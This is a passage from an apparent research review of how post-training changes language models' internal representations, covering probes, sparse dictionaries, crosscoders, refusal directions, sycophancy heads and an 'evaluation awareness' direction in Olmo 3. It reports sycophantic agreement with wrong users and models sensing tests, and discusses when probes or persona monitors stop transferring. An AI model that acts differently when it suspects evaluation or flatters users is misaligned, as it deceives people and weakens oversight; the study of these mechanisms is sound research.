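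Small-scale experiments suggest that the share could keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that, for a fixed compute budget, the share of reinforcement learning that gave the highest reward rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, though, and the exact percentages matter less than the trend because reward changed little around the optimum.

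How large post-training looks also depends on the unit of measurement. The figures from Morrison and colleagues imply that everything after the base model took about 115,000 GPU-hours for Olmo 3 32B Think, or 10.4% of the 1.1 million used for the base model. In tokens, SFT and RLVR together come to about 0.7% of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training took about 9 of 56 days, though this includes repeated runs to find good settings.

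The gap between GPU-hours and tokens arises mainly because the model has to generate its own training text during reinforcement learning. About 60% of the model's post-training GPU-hours went to generating responses, which changes no weights. The GPUs that did update the weights sat idle for about three quarters of the time, waiting for responses.

Post-training's share of compute can be larger when measured in GPU-hours than in arithmetic operations. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. But the GPUs ran at well below a tenth of their peak speed in this phase, so it accounted for only about 0.6% of operations. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that post-training took 0.3% to 0.5% of operations for OLMo 2. Comparing that with Olmo 3's 10.4% of GPU-hours would exaggerate how much post-training grew between the two generations.

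None of these percentages includes the compute used to produce synthetic data. Ai2 used another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on slower hardware, to write training data for Olmo 3 and filter out prompts that were too easy.

Compute shares have another weakness as a measure of internal change. When a company trains ten specialists and distils them into one model, training the specialists counts towards post-training compute, but only the distillation changes the final model's weights. So although a share above 10% shows that developers now put serious effort into post-training, it doesn't measure how far the final model has moved from its base.

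### Why more data need not mean more change

To estimate how far training moves a model, we need to know both the amount of data and how strongly each batch changes the weights. The effect of each batch depends partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In its own runs on Olmo 3 7B, *WildTrace* (2026) used a learning rate of 0.00008 for SFT, 80 times the 0.000001 it used for both DPO and reinforcement learning.

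Adam, the usual optimizer, divides the gradient for each weight by that gradient's recent typical size. A single update therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, however large the error was. The reinforcement learning run in *WildTrace* lasted 450 steps. If each step makes four updates, the run's 1,800 updates could move a weight by about 0.0018 in total. SFT at its full learning rate could move it as far in 23 updates.

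Such limits apply only if every update pushes in the same direction. If 1,800 equal updates point in random directions, they largely cancel, and the weight typically ends up about √1,800 ≈ 42 update lengths from where it started, rather than 1,800. How closely the updates align depends partly on how much the training data differ from what the model already writes. If the model would have written nearly the same responses anyway, the remaining errors vary from batch to batch and the updates mostly cancel. But if the responses come from another model that writes differently, they will push the weights the same way in batch after batch.

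This is one reason the source of the responses matters as well as their number. For the hybrid version of Olmo, for example, Ai2 had GPT-4.1 write many of the reasoning traces (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026). Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses only responses that the model being trained already had some chance of producing.

Penalties for moving away from the starting model also limit the change. In DPO, a preference pair's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more the model favours the better response than the reference model does. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when Δ is zero, and falls towards zero as Δ grows, so the pair stops having much effect. Doubling β halves the Δ at which this happens, so the same preference data can move a model a long way or hardly at all, depending on β.

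Neither DPO nor the KL penalty in reinforcement learning directly penalises changes in activations. A model could reorganise its internal representations without penalty as long as it gives the same probabilities on the training prompts.

The same recipe may need different settings on different base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates in SFT and DPO than the Tülu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1, a difference that can't be seen from the number of training examples.

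### Base models that have already seen instructions

Base models also changed as post-training grew. Developers now often add a mid-training phase between general pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it to mean an intermediate phase that mixes general pretraining data with more specialised data, often including code, mathematics and text in instruction format.

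*OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, as part of OLMo 2's mid-training data. Ettinger and colleagues say they deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. They also tested candidate data mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. DeepSeek-V4's mid-training includes agentic data, meaning records of models carrying out tasks with tools.

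Ai2's Olmo 3 Base has therefore already been trained on some of what an assistant does. If its activations turn out to be close to those of Olmo 3 Think, the reason could be that learning to reason requires little internal change, or that much of the change happened during mid-training, before the comparison starts. Comparing the base model with the assistant cannot distinguish these explanations.

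Mid-training can also mislead researchers who study reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the mid-training data contain the test problems, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as rewards for correct answers. A researcher who didn't know the model had already been trained on the problems might conclude that reinforcement learning needs hardly any information to teach mathematics.

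If we can compare an assistant only with its published base model, we could miss a large change made earlier, during mid-training. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the cosine similarity between the base model and the assistant is 0.98, and between the base model and its own state before mid-training it is 0.90. These correspond to angles of about 11 and 26 degrees. Depending on whether the two shifts point in opposite or similar directions, the angle between the model before mid-training and the assistant could be anywhere from 14 to 37 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine between 0.97 and 0.80.

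### How the starting checkpoint changes the verdict

"Base model" doesn't always refer to the same point in training. Morrison and colleagues count the first SFT stage of Olmo 3 as part of a "shared base", because both variants go through it. By that definition, post-training the 32B Instruct model took 0.6% as many GPU-hours as the base. Counting that stage as post-training raises the figure to 2.3%. Their definition suits their purpose of measuring environmental impact, but a researcher who used the same starting point to study representations would miss 22 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

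Experiments on internal representations show the same dependence. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested OLMo 2 7B at four published checkpoints. The model read a list that paired each entity with a task, then some distracting text, and had to recall the task for one entity. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained probes to read the correct task from the model's activations. Between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, wrong answers fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. The model made 49 errors after DPO and 48 after RLVR, and probe accuracy hardly changed.

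A study would correctly report a large improvement in how well a probe can read this information if it started from the base model, but almost none if it started from the SFT checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha have not yet released the raw results for this comparison, and they caution that it doesn't establish at which stage the underlying representation formed. The base model had already gone through mid-training, so some of the improvement may have come earlier.

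The choice of checkpoints can reverse the direction of a result. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a model spreads the variance of its activations. If pᵢ is the share of variance along direction i, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), so variance spread evenly over 100 directions gives a value of 100. In Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank at the last layer rose during SFT and DPO but fell during RLVR. These changes would partly cancel in a comparison of only the base and final models.

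The effect of the same fine-tuning also depends on how long the model was pretrained. Li and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B and fine-tuned separate copies of each on two instruction datasets. Another language model then judged which of the two resulting assistants gave better answers. With more pretraining, the weaker assistant's win rate fell from 14% to 9%, which they interpret as a sign that the two assistants had become easier to tell apart. They compared outputs rather than activations, but the result suggests that findings from one base model may not hold for a more heavily pretrained one, even with identical post-training.

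Researchers can't choose a starting point for some models because the developer hasn't released a base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this is true of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. When a base model is available but its training data aren't, researchers have to guess what it had already learned. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) guess that Qwen2.5's base models were trained on large amounts of conversation, which would explain why their dictionaries transfer unusually well to the chat versions.

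## Retests on later open models

Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, all released in 2024, allow a harder test of the early finding because at least some of their assistant versions had more post-training than the chat models of 2023. Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, went through six rounds of SFT and DPO. Researchers can download both the base and the assistant version of each model. None of them is a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1.

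### Closeness of the activations

Galichin and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text and compared the activations at an early, a middle and a late layer. In the median pair, the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations was below 0.9 for 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer. At a cosine of 0.9, the difference between two activations of equal length is 45% as long as either one.

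Most activations therefore stayed fairly close, but roughly one in seven moved a long way, which an average over all tokens would hide. The share could be higher on conversations, since post-training isn't mainly aimed at changing how a model processes web pages.

Features can shift even where the cosine similarity stays high, as they did when Chopra further trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct on inference problems. The pattern was the same but weaker on the other three tasks.

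| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference problems | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.874 |
| School maths | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 0.894 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.898 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.949 |

Chopra subtracted the old activations from the new ones and extracted the main directions of the difference. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, the top direction accounted for only 17% to 33%, so the change there was spread over many more directions.

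Chopra then pushed the original activations along the most disruptive directions, recorded which features switched on or off, and had a language model sort these features by topic. At layer 22, code-related features were the largest group both after training on maths and after training on inference problems, although neither task involves code. This suggests that narrow fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, but this evidence is based on five features in one case and four in the other.

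Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers, but the method doesn't support this. The paper cites 30 flipped features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. The method kept the ten most affected features for each direction it flagged, so these counts reflect only the three directions it flagged at layer 7 and the one at layer 22. By the cosines in the table, safety training changed features far more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

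### Base dictionaries on six assistants

To test reconstruction, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the six base models, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in three settings: the base model on pretraining text, the base model on real user chats, and the assistant on the same chats. This separates the effect of the text from that of the model, which the early swaps between base and chat models didn't do.

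Switching from pretraining text to chats raised the base dictionary's FVU by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the assistant added only 2 to 3 more. Most of the total increase of 7 to 8 points therefore came from the change in text. Someone who compared only the base model on pretraining text with the assistant on chats would wrongly attribute the whole increase to post-training.

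Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the assistants themselves, using chats. The base SAEs did about 9 points worse than these SAEs. That gap again combines the effects of post-training and of the SAEs' training data, because the base SAEs weren't trained on chats. Training a base SAE on chats would have helped separate the two effects, but they didn't do this. The gap might also have been larger with equal amounts of training data, since the assistants' SAEs had only a quarter as much as the base SAEs.

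On the two Qwen2.5 models, the base SAEs lost hardly anything in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the base models having already seen many conversations. That accounts for the small loss between base model and assistant, but less obviously for the small loss between pretraining text and chats, because the SAE had trained only on pretraining text. Another possibility is that a few directions of very large variance dominate Qwen's scores, which would keep the FVU low even if the SAEs reconstructed the other directions poorly.

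### Old features on new occasions

Galichin and colleagues argue that small changes in activations can't fully explain why base dictionaries transfer well, because the dictionaries also work on tokens whose activations changed a lot. They calculated two ratios for the tokens with a cosine similarity below 0.9.

The explained ratio compares two errors:

ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

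Here MSE is the mean squared error, x_chat and x_base are the two models' activations on the same token, and SAE(x_chat) is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the assistant's activation. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the assistant's activation than the base model's activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers.

The intersection ratio measures how far the active features overlap:

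IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

F_base and F_chat are the sets of features active on the token in each model. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each set contains 100 features, so the two models share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at a ratio of 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues call this pattern feature drift. On their account, post-training mostly keeps the old features but changes when and how strongly they activate. As a made-up example, a feature that responds to legal warnings in the base model might also respond to dangerous requests in the assistant. The dictionary would still reconstruct the activation well, but it would use different entries to do so.

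The explained ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because selecting tokens that changed a lot makes the denominator large. If both activations have length 1 and their cosine is below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 0.2. A dictionary that misses 10% of the activation's squared length therefore scores below 0.5. The ratio does show that the reconstruction follows the assistant's activation, but a value below 1 is easy to reach on these tokens.

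Galichin and colleagues don't report a baseline intersection ratio for tokens whose activations stayed similar. They need one because even a slight shift in activations can switch some features on and others off, as in Chopra's experiments. If the baseline were 0.9, the low ratios would be striking, but if it were 0.6, much of the turnover would be normal for this kind of dictionary.

The two ratios also don't rule out new features. A new concept would appear in the base model's dictionary either as an unusual mixture of old features or as reconstruction error.

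### Truthfulness and refusal

Results for concept transfer are much less uniform. On every dataset they tried, Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B persisted after post-training. They tested the direction on the instruct model both as a probe to classify statements as true or false and as a vector to flip the model's answer. They scored the flipping test as a share of the largest possible shift, so 1 would be a complete flip.

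| Statements about | Probe accuracy, instruct model's own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
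| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Averaged over the six datasets, the base model's probe was slightly more accurate than the instruct model's own (93.2% compared with 92.7%). Each direction came from five datasets and was tested on the sixth, so it also had to generalise to a new topic. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

However, the test favours finding similarity between the two models. The statements are short and unambiguous, and every prompt begins with four worked examples, so that both models answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Du and colleagues measured the direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The direction may therefore partly represent which word comes next, and the examples make predicting that word the same task for both models. The test does not show whether a probe trained on the base model could detect that an assistant is misleading a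 user in a long conversation.

Refusal directions, by contrast, had very low cosine similarity between the base and instruct models, and the base direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. Du and colleagues found the same limited transfer in Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen 1.5 model. Directions taken from the assistant model did work in the base model. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose only post-training was SFT, adding the base direction still made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the loss of transfer may depend on the later stages of training.

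One reason for the failure could be that the base direction was weak. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59% of harmless ones. When Du and colleagues did the same with the instruct model and its direction, it refused 100%. The base model may have had only a rudimentary concept of refusal. If so, post-training built up refusal more than it rotated an existing direction. Either way, a probe from the base model would be unreliable on the post-trained model.

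Galichin and colleagues studied the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B with their base dictionary. For the base model and the assistant, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then tried to approximate the assistant's refusal direction by combining the features within each list. The combination of assistant features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the combination of base model features had 0.34. Steering with the assistant features made the assistant refuse about half of harmless requests, and steering with the base model features made it refuse less than 5%.

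They interpret this as feature drift because the features all come from the base model's dictionary, but different ones become relevant to refusal. That explains part of the behaviour, but a cosine of 0.51 means that the combination accounts for only 0.51² ≈ 26% of the direction's squared length. The other 74% could be many weaker base-model features or something missing from the dictionary. Some of the mismatch between the two lists may also come from the chat formatting, which the assistant received and the base model didn't.

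### The Assistant Axis

Much of an assistant's persona has a counterpart in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three large open assistants to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged each model's activations over its responses in each role, then looked for the main directions in which the roles differ. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble an assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation in the model's normal persona minus the mean over the roles. This axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with that main direction at the middle layer of each model.

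For Gemma 2 27B, the paper could repeat the analysis on the base model, recording its activations as it read responses written by the instruct version. The main directions were nearly identical to those of the instruct version. The base model therefore distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads their responses, which is perhaps unsurprising because a bard's answers contain different words from a consultant's. This doesn't show that the base model would use these directions in the same way when it writes.

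In a steering experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Both base models then wrote more often from the perspective of therapists, consultants and similar professions, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. When completing self-descriptions, they more often mentioned traits such as friendliness and helpfulness.

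So the direction already corresponds to helpful people in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona mainly inherits from these human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the research, writes in its summary that the axes from base and post-trained models "looked very similar". The comparison in the paper's main text covers the main directions of variation among roles in one model.

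These are the largest models for which any of the studies here compared a base version with its assistant, so at least this kind of persistence isn't limited to small models. But the steering experiment moved a direction from the assistant to the base model. Refusal also transferred that way, but the base model's own refusal direction was nearly useless on the assistant. Anyone who wants to build a persona monitor on a base model and use it on an assistant would need to test transfer from the base model to the assistant.

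Post-training clearly changes where the model normally sits on the axis. The default persona lay almost at the assistant end of the range that the 275 roles covered, but it wasn't near either end of the other main directions. Conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature moved all three assistants away from that default position.

### Features that only the assistant has

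Crosscoders can be used to search directly for new features. For each token, a crosscoder uses both models' activations to calculate one activation strength f per feature. It then multiplies f by the feature's direction in each model, d_base or d_chat, to help rebuild that model's activation. If a feature doesn't help rebuild the base model's activations, training should shrink d_base to nearly zero.

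Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested whether this works, using a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a mixture of web text and chats. They compare the lengths of the two directions with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A feature with equal lengths scores 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with a score above 0.9 counts as chat-only.

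In its original design, this test can mistake shared concepts for new ones. The training loss makes the crosscoder use few features by adding a penalty of f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each feature. Minder and colleagues identify two artefacts that this penalty causes.

The first is called complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty for keeping d_base can outweigh the small gain in accuracy. Training then reduces d_base to zero, so the concept looks new even though the base model has it.

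The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder represents the concept with one feature in the assistant and with other features in the base model. The penalty doesn't prevent this. If both directions have length 1, a shared feature with activation f adds 2f to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature add f each, for the same total.

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues checked whether the assistant's direction for each supposedly new feature helped explain the base model's activations. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage would show up, and for the part it had reconstructed, where decoupling would. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had marked as chat-only turned out not to be specific to the assistant. The researchers saw similar problems in Llama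 3 models and in a crosscoder that another team had trained.

They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, on average 100 per token. This rule doesn't penalise the length of the directions, so training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also uses up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features marked as chat-only in this version passed the check.

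New features remained after the correction, and many had a clear meaning. Some respond to particular reasons to refuse, such as requests for dangerous instructions or statements based on stereotypes. Others respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or wants an answer of a certain length. Most of these are things an assistant has to recognise about a request before answering.

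Many of the new chat-only features also activate on template tokens, the special tokens that chat models use to mark where each message begins and ends. Of these features, 40% activate mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there.

Minder and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the assistant's upper layers on activations from the base model. They then measured how much different changes to those activations closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the assistant's normal ones. For the first few tokens of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the new features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. Using the assistant's real activations only at the template tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, closed as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half, or slightly more.

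This helps explain why comparisons on web pages find so little change. Much of the difference between the base model and the assistant is at the template tokens, which web pages don't contain. This also makes the new features harder to interpret. A base model may have learned little about these tokens, so some of the features may show only that the assistant has learned its chat format.

The number of chat-only features doesn't measure the whole difference either. Over full responses, the part of the assistant's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The dictionary is therefore missing something that matters for the assistant's behaviour.

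These new features don't necessarily contradict feature drift. Both studies examined Gemma 2 2B, but their methods would describe the same change differently. Suppose that the legal-warning feature from the earlier example starts to activate on dangerous requests in the assistant. A crosscoder uses one activation strength for both models, so a shared feature that became active on these requests would wrongly add the concept to the base model's reconstruction. A separate chat-only feature with the same direction avoids that error. The crosscoder would then show a new feature where a base dictionary would show an existing feature activating in a new situation. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these two cases.

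### The same components at different strengths

The evidence on computation comes mostly from one model pair, Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version. Du and colleagues mapped where the two models store facts, scaled the maps from 0 to 1, and set the lower half of the range to zero so that only a few influential places stood out. The two models' maps correlated at 0.98 or more, but such a high correlation doesn't rule out local differences. On the statements about cities, the maps correlated at 0.99 yet differed by 0.4 at one place.

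The study also examined entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a model's prediction is without changing which token it ranks first. Assistants often differ from their base models in confidence, but both had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties. These neurons therefore don't explain the difference, and its cause remains unknown.

A more detailed comparison concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after reading a wrong answer presented as correct. They also made a version that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter.

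Chen and colleagues then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with the plain question into one of the other two runs. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer. In the instruct model, two groups of heads mattered. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both altered versions, so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model will give. Some heads in earlier layers, which the researchers call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads reduced the share of questions on which the model followed the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%.

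Both groups already exist in the base model, but post-training affected them differently.

| Measure | Answer-retrieval heads | Opinion heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest in each model | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation of effects between the two models | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Slope of instruct effects against base effects | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Average effect in the base model, for the instruct model's ten strongest | 0.117 | 0.051 |
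| Average effect in the instruct model, same heads | 0.118 | 0.116 |

The heads that retrieve the answer work almost exactly as before, while those that carry the opinion have become much more influential. The averages may exaggerate this somewhat, because heads chosen for their large effect in one model will tend to look weaker in the other. The slope avoids this problem because it is calculated from all the early heads. Dividing the slope by the correlation shows that the early heads' effects vary about twice as much in the instruct model (1.33/0.68 ≈ 2.0), while the late heads' effects vary about as much as before (1.01/0.96 ≈ 1.05).

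Here, post-training clearly changes behaviour by strengthening something already in the model. This resembles the early result that fine-tuning on arithmetic improved entity tracking through the same kinds of heads. A dictionary or probe comparison could easily miss such a change, because both models contain the information about the opinion and only its influence on the answer grows.

It is less certain whether the base model has the same concept. Chen and colleagues wrote "The answer is (B)" instead of "I believe the answer is", because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to. For both models, this is a wrong statement earlier in the text, but only the instruct model had a chat template, which also attributes the statement to a user. The stronger effect could therefore come partly from the formatting.

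They also found that when a user only asks "Are you sure?", the instruct model relies on a largely different set of heads, some of which seem to suppress the original answer. They compared the two models only when the user stated an opinion, so we don't know whether those heads worked the same way before post-training.

### Which concepts persist

The concepts that persist best are those a model needs to predict ordinary text, such as whether a statement is true, what kind of character is speaking, and which of several options answers a question. Base models already represent these strongly, and post-training gives little reason to reorganise them. Concepts about how to handle a request change more. These include whether to refuse it, what exactly the user wants, and where the assistant's turn begins. Base models may represent some of them, but often weakly or without using them to choose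 a response. The opinion heads fall in between, since they persist but gain influence. This division fits the Llama 2 result, in which the refusal direction that transferred came from texts that already contained a refusal.

The difference may come from prompt format rather than the type of concept, because the two vary together in these comparisons. In the truthfulness tests, both models received the same worked examples, and in the persona comparison, the base model received finished text. For refusal in Gemma 2 2B, only the assistant had a chat template, and many of the chat-only features occur on the template itself. Base directions for refusal might transfer better if both models received the same format, and those for truthfulness might transfer worse in a real conversation.

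For now, a probe for the truth of simple statements can reasonably be carried over from a base model to its assistant. A probe for refusal, or for how the assistant interprets a request, needs to be trained or at least tested on the assistant. This is true even when a dictionary trained on the base model reconstructs the assistant's activations with low error. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B transferred with a small loss, yet the features most relevant to harmful requests were almost entirely different in the assistant.

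## Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, stage by stage

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant shows the total change, but not which stage caused it. To separate the stages, researchers use the intermediate checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo and Tülu models and of Apertus. In most of these studies, the largest change comes during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages add comparatively little. The main exception is that a representation's effect on the output can keep growing after the representation itself has settled.

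### The evaluation-awareness direction in Olmo 3

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They took the difference in mean last-token activations between the two kinds of prompt as an evaluation-awareness direction, and computed it for the base, SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and 32B.

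The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later checkpoints was 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Among the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints, it was always at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. DPO and reinforcement learning together turned the direction at most about a tenth as far as SFT had. Olmo 3's SFT stage was very large and SFT usually runs at a higher learning rate, so the difference doesn't show that SFT inherently changes representations more than DPO does.

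The base model already represented the distinction to some extent. Heidari and colleagues used the directions to separate real user chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. The base model's directions worked, and those from SFT onwards worked better. But benchmark questions also differ from chats in topic and style, so the directions may partly track those differences.

They also had another language model check whether responses to the benchmark gave any sign that the model suspected a test.

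| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B, responses with a sign | Olmo 3 32B, responses with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the 32B model, the share nearly doubled between SFT and Think, although the direction hardly moved. Steering along the direction also had a larger effect at each successive stage. So the direction settled early, but its influence on the output seems to have kept growing, much like that of the opinion heads in Llama. The responses are weaker evidence than the steering results, because nearly all the signs were weak or ambiguous. For individual prompts, position along the direction was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test.

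### Three questions about one probe

Researchers can compare probes across checkpoints in several ways, and the results can disagree because each method measures something different. Cosine similarity measures how far a probe's direction has turned. Transfer accuracy, the accuracy of an old probe on a new checkpoint, shows whether that probe still works. The accuracy of a probe refitted on the new checkpoint shows whether a linear classifier can still find the information, even if the direction has changed.

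Suppose that two classes of activations have the same bell-shaped spread in every direction and that their means are four standard deviations apart. The best probe then classifies 97.7% correctly. Along a probe whose cosine with the best one is 0.72, the means are 0.72 × 4 = 2.88 standard deviations apart, and accuracy is 92.5%. A turn of 44 degrees therefore lowers accuracy by only about five percentage points. But if the best direction stays the same (a cosine of 1) and all activations shift along it by two standard deviations, the old threshold is wrong and accuracy drops to about 75%. Refitting the probe would restore 97.7% in both cases. Real activations spread unevenly, so the losses can be larger or smaller than this.

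In Ravulapalli and Chadha's recall test on OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy jumped at SFT and then levelled off. Over post-training, the rank correlation between the probe's ranking of the possible tasks and the model's own rose from 0.367 to 0.667. Post-training thus made the information easier for the probe to read and made the model's output agree with it more closely.

The opposite happened in a version of Olmo 3 7B that Ai2 trained by reinforcement learning on code, directly from the base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested recall at several points over 2,400 training steps. When the prompt listed ten tasks, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, while refitted probes showed no trend. The output seems to have gotten worse while the information stayed in place. However, in a second analysis of training on code in the same paper, the scores of refitted probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The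 score of a probe fitted once on the base model and left unchanged fell further, to 0.714. The unchanged probe clearly went out of date faster than the information faded, but some of the information probably did fade.

If a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, that doesn't prove that information was lost on the way to the output either. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, but B's score still shows which answer is right, so a different threshold would correct its errors.

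### Answers that contradict the representation

Laubrock uses signal detection theory to distinguish a misplaced threshold from a real failure to use information. The method scores each example by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, not just by which answer is more probable. From these scores it calculates d′ = √2 · z(AUC), where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and z is the inverse normal cumulative distribution function. In the example above, d′ would be at its maximum. A general preference for one answer shifts every score equally, so it leaves d′ unchanged and can't make it negative.

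The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Laubrock used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, their post-trained versions, and three sets of texts: students' chat messages, articles from a local newspaper and summaries of textbook chapters. Probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the articles and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so telling the texts apart didn't require a deep understanding of authorship.

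The models' own answers mostly failed to use this information, and post-training made them worse on average. With the same prompt for both versions, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). On the newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B's d′ fell from −0.36 to −1.01, where negative values mean that human texts tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts. The average decline persisted with two other prompts, but individual results depended heavily on the wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts.

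Where checkpoints were available, the change mostly came during SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 went from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT, then to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RLVR. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and stayed near zero through three further stages. One exception was Olmo 3 Instruct, which on the chat messages declined only at DPO, from −0.09 to −0.30.

Post-training also changed how strongly models responded to being told what share of the texts were AI texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should add ln 16 ≈ 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six finished models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. The finished models' increases were larger partly because these models give more extreme scores in general.

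### Which layers and which positions changed

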